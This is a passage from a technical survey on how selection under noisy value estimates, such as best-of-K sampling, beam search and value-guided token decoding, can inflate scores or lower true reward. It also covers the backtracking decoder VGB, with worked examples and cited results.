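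In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where an organisation picks the option with the highest estimated value. They showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, and called the average shortfall the expected disappointment.

In the example above, the disappointment does no harm because every candidate is equally good. Disappointment can also be large when the choice matters and the decision maker chooses fairly well. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a corrected table for three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the true values are 0.2 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 for three equal options, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 42% of the time, compared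 with 33% for a random pick. When the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.54, and the choice is correct 73% of the time.

Other error distributions can inflate the winner's score more than the normal distribution does. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves upper limits on the inflation for any unbiased errors with a given total variance. For independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the inflation is at most 0.12 with four candidates and 0.27 with 16. If the errors can depend on each other in any way, the limits rise to 0.17 and 0.39.

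Inflation also appeared in a common engineering task, choosing the best of eight temperature and prompting configurations for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When each configuration answered a separate set of eight questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the winner's measured accuracy averaged 18.9 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. But the winner's true accuracy was only 2.5 points below the best. When all the configurations answered the same 64 questions, these figures fell to 3.1 and 0.4 points. Using more questions reduced the noise in each score, and using the same questions made the errors correlated across configurations, so they affected the ranking less.

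### When selection lowers the true reward

Selection is harmful if the winner's true value is, on average, below that of a candidate picked at random. With normally distributed errors of equal size, this does not happen. Suppose the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, as do the errors. The best prediction of a candidate's true value is then halfway between its score and the average. Among 16 candidates, the winner scores 0.25 above the average, of which 0.125 is a real advantage and 0.125 is inflation. In general, the real share is

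variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same split to language models that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. It borrows the formula from animal breeding, where offspring inherit only part of their parents' measured advantage. If the errors' standard deviation triples to 0.3, the winner among 16 candidates appears to be 0.56 better than average but is only 0.056 better. The real gain still increases with the number of candidates.

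Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the optimizer's curse with Bayesian methods, which here means moving each score towards the average. If all the errors have the same variance, every score moves the same fraction of the way, so the ranking stays the same and the decoder writes the same text. The correction still makes the score a better estimate of the text's value.

For selection to do harm, high scores must stop predicting high true values. Let r(u) be the average true value of candidates at score percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The winner among K candidates is at percentile u with density K × u^(K−1), so its average true value is

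∫ r(u) × K × u^(K−1) du.

A larger K shifts weight towards higher percentiles. If r rises over the whole range, each extra candidate raises the average true value, however inflated the scores are. The average can fall only if r falls over part of the range.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this formula to study best-of-K sampling of complete responses. They show that what happens at large K depends on the slope of r at the very top. If r is falling there, adding candidates eventually lowers the true reward. If r rises to a single peak and then falls, the true reward has at most one turning point as K grows. They state this for any bounded r, which is too strong. Suppose candidates succeed only if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. The highest-scored candidate then succeeds 40% of the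 time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. A developer who sees the true reward fall from K = 8 to K = 16 therefore cannot be sure that it will keep falling.

### One bad prefix in 100

A few large overestimates are enough to make r fall at the highest scores. Suppose one block in 100 from the base model makes failure certain, but the value model gives the resulting prefix a score of 1 and scores all other prefixes accurately and below 1. The mean squared error on base-model text is then 0.01 × 1² = 0.01.

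The decoder keeps a bad block whenever one appears among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^K. The following table is for the case where the other candidates' true values are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Candidates (K) | Chance that the winner is bad | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
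| 16 | 14.9% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.79 | 0.31 |

With a few candidates, the benefit of picking the best of the accurately scored blocks outweighs the small risk of picking a bad block. The chosen block's true value peaks at K = 5, and from K = 18 it is lower than with no selection. Its score keeps rising as K grows, so a developer who watched only the scores would think the text was steadily improving.

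The risk recurs at every block. Over H blocks, the decoder samples up to K × H candidates, and it enters a bad prefix with probability 1 − 0.99^(K×H). For ten blocks, that probability is 9.6% with one sample per block, 33% with K = 4 and 80% with K = 16. The value model and its mean squared error on base-model text are the same in all three cases.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward lost, compared with a good reference distribution, when a system samples K complete responses and its scores have a given mean squared error. The bound has two main terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/K and reflects the chance that none of the samples is good. The second grows as √(K × mean squared error), because the density ratio for best-of-K is at most K. For a mean squared error of 0.01, the square root is 0.2 at K = 4 and 0.4 at K = 16.

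The loss in the one-in-100 case is smaller than this second term allows. Many moderate errors can do more damage than a few extreme ones. Suppose one candidate in 16 is 0.4 worse than the rest but scores slightly above them. The mean squared error is again about 0.4²/16 = 0.01. With K = 16, the decoder keeps a bad candidate 64% of the time and loses 0.26 on average, compared with 0.09 in the table. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows as √(K × mean squared error), apart from logarithmic factors.

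This also happens with trained reward models. When Huang and colleagues used one called OASST to choose among solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K.

### A proposed limit on beam width

Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on useful beam width from the inflation itself. They model one selection among n candidates, of which exactly one is correct. The correct candidate's true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The argument has three steps:

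1. The correct candidate's score is a single draw, so on average it is not inflated.
2. The highest of the n−1 incorrect scores is inflated by about σ√(2 log(n−1)).
3. This inflation exceeds Δ once n is greater than 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), which they propose as the largest useful number of candidates.

In the paper's beam search, each of k beams produces k continuations, so n = k². If Δ is 2.33σ, the limit is about 16 candidates, or a beam width of four. If Δ equals σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates, which even a beam width of two exceeds because it produces four. The square-root formula overstates the inflation in small pools. For 15 incorrect candidates, it gives 2.33σ, but the exact average is 1.74σ.

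A larger problem is that the third step does not show that selection is harmful. When the inflation equals Δ, the best incorrect candidate scores as high on average as the correct one. The correct candidate then gets the top score roughly half the time, while a random pick from the same pool would find it only once in n attempts. Under the model's assumptions, the top-scored candidate is at least as likely to be correct as a random one. If Δ were zero, every candidate would be equally likely to get the top score, and raising the quality of the correct candidate can only improve its chance.

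The next table gives the probabilities for Δ = σ, where the proposed limit is 2.6 candidates. In the last two columns, each candidate independently has a 25% chance of being correct.

| Candidates | One correct: random pick | One correct: top score | 25% correct: random pick | 25% correct: top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 25% | 45% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 25% | 64% |

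If the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, accuracy falls as the pool grows because every added candidate is incorrect. The accuracy of a random pick falls even faster. A real decoder draws all its candidates from the same base model, so a larger pool usually contains more correct ones. Accuracy then rises with the number of candidates, even though the inflation exceeds Δ.

The paper describes the limit on search in two incompatible ways. In one passage, it treats the limit as a cautious lower bound, so search certainly helps below it and may still help above it. Elsewhere, it treats the limit as a necessary condition, so search beyond it degrades performance. Only the first description is consistent with the model.

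### Perplexity and process rewards on MR-BEN

Dalal and colleagues also ran beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. They scored unfinished solutions either with Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, or by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model that wrote it. Lower perplexity gave a higher score. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

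| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward, width 1 | Process reward, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

A width of one involves no selection, so the two scorers start from almost the same accuracy. With the process reward model, all three base models did best at a width of four, the largest tested. With perplexity, search did not help Qwen and seems to have lowered the accuracy of Llama and Mistral. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, but the standard errors at width four are 3.4 and 2.7 points, so these declines are only suggestive.

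The comparison shows that the choice of scorer matters much more than the width, but it does not test the formula. Dalal and colleagues never measure Δ or σ. They infer each scorer's limit from the accuracy results, then find that the same results agree with it. If the declines are real, they are evidence against the noise model, since equal and independent errors would make selection less useful but not worse than a random pick. A more natural explanation is that perplexity gives better scores to text that is fluent or predictable for reasons unrelated to correctness, and that some of this text is more often wrong.

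In a case study, Dalal and colleagues examine Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions, where accuracy was 63.0% without search and 59.7% with search at width four. In 25 cases, search produced a wrong answer that scored better than the correct unguided answer, which they call reward inversion. However, search repeatedly selects for high scores, so its answer would usually score better whether it was right or wrong. A more informative comparison would include the cases where search corrected an unguided mistake.

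They also suggest looking at the margin between the two best scores. In biology, 44.3% of 2,770 selections had a margin below 0.1, and in one of them an incorrect answer beat the correct one by 0.009. Small margins suggest the scorer often can't tell the top two candidates apart. But margins can also be small when both candidates are equally good, and in the one-in-100 example the bad prefix wins by a large margin. Checking a sample of choices against the final reward is therefore more reliable.

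### Unequal, heavy-tailed and systematic errors

The limit on beam width grew out of earlier work on Atari games by some of the same researchers, which identified a mechanism by which looking ahead can hurt performance. In *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021), Hallak, Dalal and colleagues had agents that already played well look ahead in an exact simulator before each move. The agents chose the move that led to the highest estimated value. In many games this lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play.

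Hallak and colleagues attribute the drop to unequal errors. The agent's estimates are worse for situations that its own moves rarely lead to, because it has to extrapolate. In one frame of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving paddle, the correct move was left. The agent was about to lose the ball, and it accurately estimated that the position after moving left was poor. It had rarely seen the positions after the other moves and overrated them, so the search chose to move right. For moves the agent would not normally make, the Bellman error was 1.5 times as large in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite.

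Unequal errors can make selection worse than a random choice even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose half of the base model's blocks are familiar to the value model, with a true value of 0.6 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The other half are unfamiliar, with a true value of 0.5 and errors ten times as large. A randomly chosen block has an average true value of 0.55. Picking the highest-scored of four candidates leaves that average almost unchanged. With 16 candidates, the winner is an unfamiliar block 89% of the time, and its average true value drops to 0.51. Shrinking each score in proportion to its own uncertainty would change the ranking here, but not if the errors were equal.

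The 2026 beam-search model gives every candidate the same noise. Under this assumption, the inflation makes the scores too optimistic but does not give worse candidates an advantage over a random pick.

When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score is usually the result of one huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model each score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and accept only responses that score above a threshold. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of accepted responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and the true values have no upper limit, this average grows without bound.

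In the heavy-tailed case, very strong selection therefore loses the gains that milder selection would have made. It does not push the average below the base model's, because an independent error is as likely to favour a good response as a bad one. In the one-in-100 example, the average can fall below the base model's because the overestimated prefixes always fail.

Kwa and colleagues found that the Starling 7B reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. A value model with outputs between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, but it can still give its top score to bad prefixes.

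Systematic errors can remain no matter how much data of the usual kind is collected. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a regression model predicts the outcome of a treatment whose strength ranges from 0 to 1. The fitted model is accurate and well calibrated on data from randomly assigned strengths. Choosing the strength with the highest prediction selects the maximum, where the actual outcome is zero. The model has the wrong form, and its error is largest where its prediction is highest. Testing it on a second random sample would not reveal the problem.

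A value model could make a similar mistake about text. If the base model's detailed solutions succeed more often, the value model may learn to score detail highly in general, including padding that the base model seldom produces. A decoder choosing among many candidates then favours padding at every block.

### Token logits as implicit values

Beam search can also fail without a separate value model. Ordinary beam search keeps the text with the highest total log probability under the language model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Supervised Optimism Correction* that these probabilities already contain learned values, and that beam search exploits errors in those values. Dalal and colleagues credit this finding to Luo and colleagues.

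A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Zhang and colleagues interpret each logit as Q(prefix, z), the value of adding token z, and define the value of the prefix as

V(prefix) = log Σ exp(Q(prefix, z)).

The log probability of a token is then Q − V, where Q is the value of adding the token and V is the value of the prefix before it. If Q always equals the V of the longer prefix, the intermediate terms cancel when beam search adds up the log probabilities, leaving the Q of the latest token minus the V of the prompt. The prompt's V is the same for all candidates, so beam search keeps those with the highest implicit value, and an overestimate at any step can put the wrong candidate ahead.

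Their remedy applies during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They add a term to the usual loss:

loss = imitation loss − λ × V(prefix), averaged over prefixes in the worked solutions.

Here λ, usually 0.2, sets the strength of the correction. The added term raises the implicit value of prefixes from the training solutions, so that overrated alternatives are less likely to outscore them.

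The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 10,300 solutions. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. The beam width is five. Gaokao is China's college entrance examination.

| Test | Standard, greedy | Standard, beam | Corrected, greedy | Corrected, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.3% | 54.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | 56.0% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% |
| Gaokao | 51.9% | 28.6% | 49.1% | 51.4% |

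The correction improved beam search by 19 to 33 points, mostly by recovering what beam search had lost. Corrected beam search was 4.4 points better than greedy decoding from the standard model on MATH-500, and the difference was less than a point in the other two comparisons. The gains were smaller in most other settings. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller dataset, the correction raised beam search accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 75.4% but reduced greedy accuracy from 76.3% to 69.4%.

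These results show that the extra term makes a model work better with beam search, but they are weaker evidence that the logits are values. Adding the same number to every logit after a prefix raises V by that number but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the imitation loss, unchanged, so imitation does not determine V. Such shifts can also lower the extra term without limit while having no effect on what beam search selects.

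The cancellation of terms does not show that beam search keeps the solutions most likely to be correct. Any language model satisfies the required condition if the value of a prefix is defined as its total log probability. Under that definition, beam search keeps the prefixes with the highest implicit value only in the sense that it keeps the most probable text. The probability a model assigns to a solution differs from the chance that the solution is correct, and fine-tuning on worked solutions provides no direct information about what happens after a mistake.

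The improvement may have a simpler explanation. The correction mainly makes the model more confident about tokens it already predicts well, which could help beam search keep to the style of the training solutions, whether or not the logits measure future success. The derivative of the combined loss gives the push on each logit during training. This is 1 − (1−λ)p for the token in the training solution and −(1−λ)p for any other token, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1. Ordinary training pushes the two logits apart by 0.2, while the combined loss with λ = 0.2 pushes them apart by 0.36. If the probabilities are reversed, the correction reduces the push from 1.8 to 1.64.

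Beam search may also have failed because it favours short texts. Every additional token lowers the total log probability, and the algorithm in the paper does not adjust for length. The accuracy figures alone can't separate this effect from that of overestimated values.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their extra term brings the values of neighbouring prefixes closer together. But the proof uses −log V as the term, while the loss they define equals −V. If each prefix's value could change independently, a training step on −V would raise all the values equally and leave the differences between them unchanged.

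## How errors accumulate over a long response, and how backtracking limits this

A tokenwise decoder makes 500 guided choices in a 500-token response, and errors too small to matter in any one choice can together move its output far from the target distribution. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the errors and on how consistent the estimates for neighbouring prefixes are. A decoder can limit this drift if it is able to erase tokens when later estimates show that they were a mistake.

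The target is again the optimal distribution for the whole-response objective, which weights each base-model response by exp(reward/β). Let W(prefix) be the average of exp(reward/β) over base-model completions, so that the soft value is β log W. If a response can only pass or fail a requirement, W is the chance that the base model's completion passes, and the target keeps only passing responses. In both cases, the tokenwise rule is π(z) ∝ p(z) × W(prefix + z). This rule samples exactly from the target if W is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues study decoders that have only an estimate of W, written Ŵ.

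### A 10% error repeated at every token

In their first example, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response meets the requirement if it contains no c. With n tokens left to write, W is (2/3)^n if there is no c so far, and 0 otherwise. The target is therefore uniform over strings of a's and b's. If Ŵ is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in a, and exact for all others, the decoder still never writes c, but it chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524 instead of 0.5.

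Total variation distance measures the resulting drift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of responses, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In this example only the number of a's matters. Over H tokens, the target has H/2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √H/2, and the decoder raises the average by 0.0238H. If both counts are roughly normal, the distance is

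2Φ(0.0238√H) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This gives 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.66 at 1,600 and 0.98 at 10,000, although no estimate is ever wrong by more than 10%.

All of these responses still meet the requirement, so testing the reward alone would not reveal a problem, but they are less varied than they should be. At 10,000 tokens, the decoder writes any given string with equal numbers of a's and b's about 85,000 times less often than it should.

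With a KL penalty, the drift also lowers the objective, which is expected reward minus the penalty. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if every soft-value estimate is within ε of the true value, the loss over H tokens is at most 2Hε. An error of 0.001 therefore allows a loss of up to 0.2 over 100 tokens. In a version of the three-letter example, the loss does grow in proportion to H.

### Estimates that arrive one token late

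In the second example, the base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is 1/H. Under the target distribution, each token is then independently 1 with probability e/(1+e), or about 0.73. The value model assigns each prefix the W that is correct for the prefix one token shorter.

Both extensions of a prefix now have the same score, so the decoder writes 1 only half the time, like the base model. Its average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73. Yet for responses of 100 tokens, no soft-value estimate is off by more than 0.0062.

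The value model's estimate shows whether each choice was good one token later, when a decoder that only adds text can no longer change the choice. Learned values could easily behave this way in mathematics, if the estimate falls after a bad step only once the step's consequences appear in the next line.

### Consistent estimates

The probability of a whole response shows where the drift comes from. The tokenwise rule gives each token the probability p(z) × Ŵ(prefix + z)/A(prefix), where A(prefix) is the base-model average of Ŵ over all one-token extensions. Multiplying these probabilities over a response and regrouping the terms gives

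π(response) = p(response) × [Ŵ(response)/Ŵ(prompt)] × product of Ŵ(prefix)/A(prefix) over all unfinished prefixes.

If the estimates are consistent, Ŵ(prefix) equals A(prefix) for every prefix, so the whole product is 1. The decoder then samples exactly from the optimal distribution for the reward implied by the estimates for complete responses.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimates are consistent and within a factor κ of the truth, the total variation distance from the target is at most √(2 log κ), however long the response is. Without consistency, their bound is larger by a factor of H, the number of tokens in the response. With κ = 1.1, the consistent bound is 0.44, while the other is uninformative from three tokens onwards because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. The distance in the consistent case is actually below 0.1, because no response's probability can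 be off by more than a factor of κ², or 1.21.

The estimates in the three-letter example are inconsistent. For a prefix ending in b, the average over its extensions is 5% above the prefix's own estimate, and for one ending in a it is 4.5% below. Keeping the estimates for complete strings and recomputing the earlier ones as averages, working backwards from the end, makes them consistent. Complete strings ending in a are still overrated by 10%, but every unfinished string without a c is now overrated by the same 5%, which doesn't affect the choice between a and b. Only the last letter is skewed, and the distance is 0.024 at any length.

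### What consistency suggests about training

Bootstrapping with exact averages pushes estimates directly towards consistency, whereas Monte Carlo estimates are only as consistent as they are accurate. This suggests that a biased but consistent value model may guide decoding better than a less biased but inconsistent one. For example, a model that overrates every string beginning with "a" by 20% skews only the first letter, so the distance is 0.045 at any length, whereas the inconsistent 10% error produces a distance of 0.66 at 1,600 tokens.

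This is an inference from the theorem, and it depends on averaging the right quantity. The bootstrapped version of controlled decoding averages ordinary prefix values, which the decoder then exponentiates. Exponentials of consistent values are not consistent, so the theorem does not apply even if the values are exact. The theorem does apply if the decoder multiplies base-model probabilities directly by success probabilities, or if training and decoding both use soft values.

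Training also leaves some inconsistency. If Ŵ(prefix) is 1% above A(prefix) at every step of a response, the decoder overproduces that response by a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000.

Experiments offer only indirect support. Rohatgi and colleagues point to a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that implicit values guide individual tokens better than explicitly trained ones. An implicit value comes from the ratio between a fine-tuned model's probabilities and the base model's, so it is consistent by construction. The comparison by Mudgal and colleagues is inconclusive because their two scorers performed about equally well on helpfulness, and exact averaging had other advantages on the length task.

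A consistent value model can still have the wrong reward. If it overrates finished solutions that sound confident, consistency only ensures that the decoder follows this mistaken preference. But consistency does make the preference easier to detect. In the three-letter example, the drifting decoder behaves exactly as if each letter a multiplied a response's weight by 1.1. Consistent estimates for that reward would be too high by a factor of 117 for a complete string with 50 a's, whereas the inconsistent estimates produce the same text and are never off by more than 10%.

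### A decoder that can erase tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a decoder called VGB, which adds one possible move to the tokenwise rule:

1. Start from the prompt.
2. With probability 1/2, do nothing in this step. (The proof needs these idle steps so that the process settles into a stable long-run distribution.)
3. Otherwise, give each one-token extension the weight p(z) × Ŵ(prefix + z), and give the option of erasing the last token the weight Ŵ(prefix).
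4. Choose one option with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps. Return the text if it is complete at that point, and otherwise start again.

The decoder has nothing to erase at the prompt, and its only move from a complete response is to erase. If the true final reward is available, the decoder uses it instead of Ŵ for complete responses.

For example, a base model might write G or B with equal probability and then always write x. The response Gx meets the requirement and Bx does not, but the value model gives G and B the same score, and its scores differ only after x is written.

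| Current text | Weight of erasing | Weight of writing | Chance of erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | none | G: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25; B: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0% |
| G | 0.5 | x: 1 × 1 = 1 | 33% |
| B | 0.5 | x: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 98% |

An ordinary tokenwise decoder writes B half the time and then has to finish with Bx. If VGB writes B, it almost always erases it at its next active step. Back at the prompt, it may write B again or write G. From G, it writes x two times out of three, and otherwise erases G and returns to the prompt. A walk that stops at the first complete response ends with Gx 97% of the time.

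Over a long run, the walk moves from a prefix to its extension as often as it moves back. An overestimate makes the decoder more likely to write a token, but also more likely to erase it. Errors in the values of unfinished prefixes therefore change how much time the walk spends on those prefixes, but not the proportions of complete responses, which depend only on p(response) × Ŵ(response). In the example, the long-run ratio of Gx to Bx is 100 to 1. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced this kind of walk in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform random samples of them.

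Erasing slows decoding. With exact estimates, the weight of erasing equals the total weight of writing, so the decoder is as likely to shorten the text as to lengthen it. The length follows an unbiased random walk, which takes an average of H² moves to reach H tokens, not counting idle steps. That is 289 moves for 17 tokens and 250,000 for 500.

### What the theorems guarantee

The stronger of the two theorems assumes that the decoder has the true final reward and that Ŵ is within a factor of 1+ε of W for every unfinished prefix. After on the order of H² × (1+ε)⁴ × log(1/δ) steps, ignoring further logarithms, VGB holds a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)H). Given that it does, the response's distribution is within δ of the target in total variation.

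The errors thus affect only the running time. In the example with late estimates, ε is at most 1, which multiplies the number of steps by 16. Restarting until the walk ends on a complete response raises the total to about H³ steps. A variant that makes the walk spend more time at complete responses brings the total back to about H². Each step also requires an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, or a sampling method that avoids computing them all.

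Learned values can hardly satisfy the assumption for every prefix. The true W of a doomed prefix is zero, so a positive estimate for even one such prefix violates the assumption.

The weaker theorem requires the learned values to be accurate only on average and does not need the true reward. For each prefix length, the averages of Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ over prefixes from the target distribution must both be at most 1+ε. This condition is stronger than low average error on base-model text, which the earlier counterexamples show is not enough. VGB then runs for on the order of H⁵ × (1+ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps and returns the text from a random step. Except for a fraction δ of the target's responses, it produces each response with at least δ/(48H(1+ε)²) times the target's probability.

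For H = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this allows VGB to write a good response up to 1.9 million times too rarely. At that length, an ordinary tokenwise decoder with late estimates writes a typical target response about 10^48 times too rarely. If a program can check whether a response is correct, sampling repeatedly from VGB and keeping a correct answer nearly matches the target's success rate, with a number of samples proportional to H. However, the theorem's bound on computation includes H⁵/δ⁴, which is 10^19 here. The researchers did not try to optimise these powers, and the theorem shows that the computation needed is polynomial in the response length, but not that it is practical.

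Without the true reward, errors in the value estimates for complete responses affect VGB's output however long the walk runs. Suppose 1% of base-model responses are failures that the value model scores as 1, while the rest have a correctly estimated reward of 0.5. At β = 0.1, each failure has exp(5) = 148 times the weight of an ordinary response, so failures make up 60% of VGB's long-run output. If the walk used the failures' true reward of 0, their share would be less than 0.01%. Backtracking therefore helps most where a program can check the final answer, since a reward model's score would add its own errors.

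### Experiments with backtracking

The experimental version of VGB stops at the first complete response, so it runs faster but no longer has the guarantee. When the vocabulary is large, it samples 32 candidate tokens at each step instead of using the full vocabulary.

Rohatgi and colleagues first trained small networks on the three-letter task, with responses of five to ten letters. VGB came closer to the target than the tokenwise decoder did, and its advantage increased with length. With plenty of training data, the number of steps VGB took grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts, but it seemed to grow faster when data were scarce.

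In a second task, the estimates are late only because of how networks learn. The base model writes bits in groups of four or five, and the last bit of each group records whether the earlier ones contain an odd number of 1s. A response is correct if all these check bits are 0. Networks learn to read a check bit much sooner than they learn to predict it, so for much of training the estimate doesn't reflect a mistake until one token after the decoder makes it. A decoder that guesses correctly half the time in each of ten groups gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. VGB can repair each group as it goes. After the earliest stages of training, it found correct responses in less wall-clock time than the tokenwise decoder, and its advantage was larger for longer responses.

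The most informative test used a small language model trained on strings of balanced brackets. Square brackets made up 80% of the training text, and the model did badly after prompts of round brackets. The researchers chose one such prompt, trained a value model on 10,000 completions of it, and drew 3,000 completions from each decoder without giving the decoder the true reward. Each completion has 17 tokens. A step is one move for VGB and one candidate token for best-of-K.

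| Decoder | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Tokenwise guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8, one token at a time | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32, one token at a time | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| Best of 32, blocks of 8 | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Adding the option to erase text raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2% with the same value model. Best-of-8 was even more accurate, but it kept producing the same few completions. Increasing K from 8 to 32 reduced best-of-K's accuracy by about five points. This drop is consistent with the method exploiting errors in the value model, but the result comes from only one prompt and one value model.

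Momentum makes the walk more likely to keep moving in its current direction, which reduced the number of steps by a factor of five. But it also removed VGB's advantage over the tokenwise decoder in matching the target distribution. The researchers tested this on 12 prompts, giving all the decoders the true reward and comparing where opening brackets appeared. The tokenwise decoder's average error was 0.39 and VGB's was 0.25, with VGB better on every prompt. With momentum, VGB's error was about the same as the tokenwise decoder's.

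In the same test, one could also resample from the base model until a completion is correct, which gives samples that follow the target distribution exactly. VGB needed fewer steps than resampling on 10 of the 12 prompts, but the saving was never more than a factor of about 2.3. Its advantage should be larger on tasks where the base model almost never succeeds.

Results on code were mixed. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better, with an error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) against 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for the tokenwise decoder. The two produced almost the same share of distinct test cases, 37.4% and 37.0%, and the tokenwise decoder did slightly better on the mix of data types, though the difference was within the standard error. VGB was also more accurate when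 the value model's input was an average of the base model's internal states over the whole response so far, but not when the input was only the state at the last token. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that the last state mostly reflects recent tokens.

VGB can work without a trained value model. In one test, the same Qwen model had to write 32 tokens without the letter e, which it managed in only six of 10,000 unguided attempts. The standard method blocks any token containing an e, which led to spellings such as "hamburgars". VGB instead used a crude estimate of the value: α^(tokens left) if the text so far has no e, and 0 otherwise. If the next token avoids e with probability s, the chance of erasing the last token is α/(α+s). With α = 0.5, this is 36% when s is 0.9 and 91% when s is 0.05, so VGB is more likely to backtrack when an e is hard to avoid. A language model judge rated VGB's sentences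 as more coherent than the standard method's for a wide range of α.

### Bounds that add errors over steps

Two papers from 2026 also bound the total error of guided sampling. They cover autoregressive models and diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over a series of steps.

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a decoder that follows learned soft values exactly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and e(t) is the root-mean-square error of log Ŵ on base-model text at step t, their bound on the total variation distance becomes

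½ × exp(1/β) × √(Σ e(t)²).

If the error is the same at every step, this bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, as the distance in the three-letter example does at first. At β = 1, an error of 0.007 per step is small enough to keep the distance below 0.1 over 100 steps. At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees the same distance only if the error per step is below one millionth, because the factor in front rises from 1.4 to 11,013. The bound is therefore useful only for mild guidance. It does not contradict the counterexample about mean squared error, because β shrinks in that example as the response gets longer.

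Following the learned values exactly can take many samples, so Madhow and colleagues use an approximation. The decoder proposes a continuation and accepts it with a probability that depends on how the continuation's estimated value compares with a learned baseline for the current text. Estimates above the baseline cause a small sampling error, because an acceptance probability cannot exceed 1. These errors add up linearly, so keeping the total to 0.1 over 100 steps allows 0.001 per step. The developer can reduce them by raising the baseline, which lowers the acceptance rate, but extra sampling does not correct the value model's own errors.

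*ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates W from fresh completions, without a trained value model. At each of I guidance steps, the method samples M candidate continuations and completes each one K times. It then keeps one candidate with probability proportional to its average exp(reward/β) over its completions. If each estimate is within ε of the truth, the paper's bound on the distance from the target grows as I/√M + Iε, ignoring logarithms.

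Taken literally, the formula favours I = 1, which means choosing once among complete responses. Li and colleagues reject this reading because the bound assumes the same error at every step, and real errors may vary. The bound also assumes that candidates can differ in W as much at every step as complete responses do. Short continuations usually differ less, so fewer candidates should be enough.

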